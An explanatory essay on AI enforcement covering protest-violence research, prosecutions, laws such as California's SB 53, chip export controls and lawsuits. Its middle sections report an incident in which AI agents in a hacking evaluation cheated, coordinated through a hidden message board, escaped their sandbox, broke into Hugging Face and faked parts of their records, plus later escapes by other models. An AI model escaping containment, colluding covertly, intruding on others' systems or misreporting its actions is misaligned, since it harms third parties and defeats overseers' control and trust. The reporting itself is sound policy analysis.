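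Real events give more mixed results. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Democrats, the party more sympathetic to civil rights by then, gained votes in counties near nonviolent protests. He used rainfall to separate the effect of violent protests from other causes, and estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite after the 1992 Los Angeles riot, when local voters became more willing to fund public schools. The results may differ because the Los Angeles voters lived near the riot and knew the grievances behind it.

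Violence by one faction of a movement can also increase support for another. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two experiments about the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants. When a radical group used tactics such as property destruction, participants became more supportive of a moderate group in the same movement because the moderate group looked reasonable by comparison. An advocate of violence could cite this result, but the participants could easily tell the two groups apart, which may be harder after a real attack.

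None of these studies is about a lone attacker trying to kill an executive, though research on terrorism comes closer. Max Abrahms examined 28 groups on the American government's list of foreign terrorist organisations and found that they achieved only 7 per cent of their policy goals. Groups that mostly attacked civilians did worst, and he argues that governments took the attacks as proof that the attackers wanted to destroy their societies, whatever the groups demanded. But terrorist groups tend to have goals that would be hard to achieve by any method, so the low figure may overstate how much the violence hurt them.

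Violence has sometimes achieved narrower aims. Animal rights extremists drove several scientists out of their fields with letter bombs and threats. English farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830 delayed their spread in the counties where they rioted. The delay gave labourers a few more winters of wages that their families depended on. Frightening a few researchers out of one AI company would give no comparable benefit to someone who fears extinction.

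## What enforcement against AI has done so far

Most voters in the June poll wanted binding rules for AI, and some already exist. Governments can prosecute people who misuse AI, fine or sue the companies that build it, and stop rival countries from buying AI chips. AI companies also police their customers.

### Users

Prosecutors rarely need a special law to charge someone who commits a crime with AI. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a 25-year-old man a suspended three-year sentence for using chatbots to help make malicious software. The same month, a British court jailed a man for 18 years for offences that included using AI to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Court records usually list the offence and not the tool, so nobody has a reliable count of such cases.

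AI companies can act faster because they can close an account without a trial. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic reported banning a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it said it had closed the accounts of what it believed was a Chinese state group that had attacked about 30 targets. Both attacks were under way before Anthropic stopped them.

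Bans have not ended this kind of misuse. Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still documenting attackers' use of Claude in June 2026, by then for more complex stages of their operations. A banned user can open another account or download an open model, much as the operators of denial-of-service websites returned within days under new addresses.

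Companies also pass information to the authorities. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI sent 75,027 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation cases, compared with 947 in the same period a year earlier. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. It sets no similar duty when a user seems to be planning a massacre, so companies decide for themselves whether to report the user.

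OpenAI misjudged a case in Canada in 2025, when it flagged the account of the person later accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, OpenAI agreed after the shooting to change how it works with Canadian police. British Columbia has since sued the company. A lower threshold for reporting might have helped here, but it would also lead OpenAI to report many harmless people to the police, because real attackers are so rare.

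Florida wants to hold the developer responsible as well as the user. After prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025, the state opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, has also called for criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool and was not responsible for the shooting.

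### Developers

California's SB 53 was the first American law to set broad safety rules for developers of the most advanced models. It took effect in January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a hundred times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Like Anthropic's proposed bill, the law counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

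Companies choose their own safeguards under SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that legislators risked entrenching poor rules if they acted early and leaving people exposed to serious danger if they waited. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules for general-purpose models.

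| Law | In force | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety plan; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety plan; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

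Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, though the audits don't begin until 2028. In July 2026, the EU postponed its law's duties for high-risk systems, a separate category from general-purpose models, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*.

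The American fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the largest developers. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Under Becker's condition, a $1 million fine would deter little. A firm that saved $50 million by skipping a safeguard would still be $49 million ahead after paying the fine, even if regulators were certain to catch it. The European fine could deter far more, because it is based on 3 per cent of a full year's revenue, and 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter alone is $510 million.

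Before passing SB 53, the California Legislature cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. It also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, a change that mattered within months.

### Chips and access to models

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions are more a form of denial than of deterrence, and they seem to have had some effect. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money.

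Smuggling weakens the controls. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest estimate is more than 600 times the number of chips the MIRI draft would let a private owner hold in one cluster.

In December 2025 American prosecutors announced their case against a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. One company and its owner had pleaded guilty, and officials had seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. At about $31,000 a chip, the case involved roughly 5,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the central estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Smugglers have less reason to fear prosecution if they expect the government to legalise the trade, and on the day of the announcement President Trump said he would let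 Nvidia sell one of the models involved, the H200, to approved customers in China.

Penalties against established companies can be large enough to deter. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of about $45 million linked to a Chinese military university. That penalty, about three times the value of the sales, would deter a similar company that expected the government to catch it at least a third of the time.

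The government has also restricted access to finished models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Persuasion quotes the head of the National Security Agency saying Mythos had broken into almost all of its classified systems within hours. When Anthropic released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic then had to disable both, but has since released newer Fable models to the public.

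The episode shows how quickly denial can work while a model runs only on its developer's computers. The order took effect far faster than a court case could have, and officials can't recall smuggled chips or downloaded models in the same way. But it cut off ordinary customers as well as dangerous ones. It also came from an administration that prefers voluntary commitments and had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models only weeks earlier.

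### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to, so any misuse by OpenAI was reckless rather than intentional.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those 198 may have no solution. Agents working on these unsolved tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

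The agents were supposed to work separately, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to generate the hidden codes. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

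OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity disabled the software system. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the message board, and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had been doing.

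The agents had a new board by 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July, when it noticed unusual activity on its own network, and identified itself as the source two days later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents reached only five datasets of customer content at Hugging Face, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

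#### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI voluntarily let in outside investigators. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. METR took no payment, so it avoided one temptation that the Gujarat pollution auditors had faced, but it accepted roughly $400,000 of free computing for its experiments.

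OpenAI still set the limits of the investigation. It could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report discloses every removal that was important to its conclusions. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its wording and redactions. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this because they wouldn't need an invitation.

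#### The state's response

California's SB 53 did not apply to the break-in. At a hearing in August, an official from the state's emergency services office said it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone. An AI's deception of its developer can also be reportable, and METR found that agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

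California therefore turned to older laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In the suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly for misleading people about its safety. OpenAI says it has been open about the problem and that the suit singles it out for something every major laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

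The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two entities would together owe $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2020 a California judge counted individual misleading communications and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million over its pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court later upheld $302 million of that penalty.

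The other remedies could matter more than the fine. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a judge to order the company to change how it tests models, which could prevent later incidents.

A criminal case would be harder to bring. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company could face charges under the federal computer crime law if it switched off safeguards and left a model connected to a network, because one offence covers reckless damage. But that offence applies only if someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. OpenAI's staff did not intend to access Hugging Face's computers, and an AI agent cannot stand trial. Hugging Face's chief executive believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. He said his company lacked the time and money for a lawsuit, and he asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead.

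#### What could have been prevented

The state might have had a chance to step in if SB 53 had required reports of escapes from a test environment. A report based on the late-May sighting would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. A report based on the 27 June alarm would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour limit would have required the second report by 30 June.

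A report helps only if the person who receives it understands the danger and can act. OpenAI's staff saw the June alarm and let the test continue, and a state official might have done the same. SB 53 also does not give California the power to halt a training run.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the incident would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. An auditor might well have noticed that supposedly isolated agents shared a software system. A shutdown switch would probably have made less difference, because OpenAI could already stop the test and saw no need to.

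OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants a tougher SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the law to make developers monitor models during training and testing for signs that they could break into other organisations' systems. Such monitoring would address the weakness seen in June and July more directly than a larger fine for the break-in.

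Heavy fines can also give companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose the penalty for an escape is $10 million and regulators would discover an unreported escape 10 per cent of the time. A company that reports pays $10 million, while one that stays silent expects to pay $1 million. Reporting would be cheaper only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeded $90 million. Anthropic's experience suggests that incidents often go unnoticed. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, two of which had not noticed.

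### Suing to stop development

Some plaintiffs want courts to stop AI development instead of punishing accidents. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reports that they want to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models. Such a ban would be close to total prohibition, though a judge would impose it and it would bind only five companies.

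Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must show that they have lost money or property, because California's unfair competition law has required this of private plaintiffs since 2004. A catastrophe that has not happened has caused no such loss. The state's Supreme Court eased the requirement in 2023, when it held that an organisation can qualify by spending its own resources to counter an unfair practice. Even if the nonprofits meet the requirement, they would have to persuade a judge to restrain a whole industry on the basis of a disputed forecast.

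WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that in late September Florida's attorney general, Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. The order would work like a licence. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that it might have no force outside Florida, and OpenAI is based in California.

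Both suits use the industry's warnings as evidence. The nonprofits cite company leaders who have said that AI could threaten humanity. Florida's motion quotes Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, who sees "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. In the motion, Florida tells OpenAI that it is "answering your cry for help". Warnings about catastrophic risk have therefore become a legal liability for the people who give them. Executives could respond by acting on their warnings, but they could also stop giving them on their lawyers' advice.

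### Relying on the companies

The Trump administration has tried to minimise compulsory rules. In December 2025 the president signed an order meant to discourage state AI laws, which would include SB 53, in favour of a single national policy. His June 2026 order on AI security rejected "overly burdensome regulation". The accord that technology companies signed in September created no body to supervise it, as an opinion piece in Common Dreams points out.

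No regulator has made an AI company stop training its most capable models, but OpenAI has done so voluntarily. On 25 September it said it had paused all such training, along with any testing or use of the models that involved tools, because an agent had escaped during a training run five days earlier. It was the company's second pause in less than three months. By then at least 15 states were demanding answers about the July attack and Florida was already suing, so it is unclear how voluntary the decision was.

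OpenAI also kept the right to decide when to resume. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if their models came near certain danger levels, KQED reports. A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to rivals that carry on, which is presumably one reason OpenAI asked in September for rules covering the whole industry.

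Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, joined an Illinois legislator that month in calling for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener did not support a full pause, because anyone can already download open models, many of them from overseas.

### Enforcement across borders

No international body can yet penalise an AI developer. The Paris Call contains no penalties, deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it. In September the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for AI accidents and emergencies. In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee regards such safeguards as perhaps the least that rival governments can agree on. A hotline cannot enforce anything, but it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack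 by the other.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that company leaders' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Countries could use trade to help enforce such rules. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU should admit AI products to their combined markets only if the developers accept testing before release and independent audits. They want these countries to agree on red lines in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of their proposal.

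Closing a market threatens no one with violence, and American companies would have to take the loss of so many customers seriously. But it would put little pressure on a military project or a company willing to sell only at home. The sanctions and export controls that ControlAI proposes could put pressure even on a state with nothing to sell, as long as it still needed imported chips.

### Whether any of this reduces the risk

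It is too early to say whether these laws make anyone safer. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. As with the decades without a nuclear war, even a long period without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the laws work, because nobody knows how many catastrophes to expect without them.

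Counting smaller incidents is more practical, but the counts depend on what companies disclose. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had made 27 losses of control public by November but had reported more than 80 to investigators. A law requiring it to publish them all would roughly triple the public count, and might look like a failure even if the agents behaved no worse. California will start publishing annual summaries of critical incidents by January 2027, but without naming the companies, and an event like the Hugging Face break-in would not count as critical.

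A better measure might be how long a company takes to stop an agent after an alarm. OpenAI took about three weeks after the alarm of 27 June to begin shutting down the tests for good. On 20 September, according to the complaint, it detected an escaped agent within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, but inspectors could record this delay for every escape at every company.
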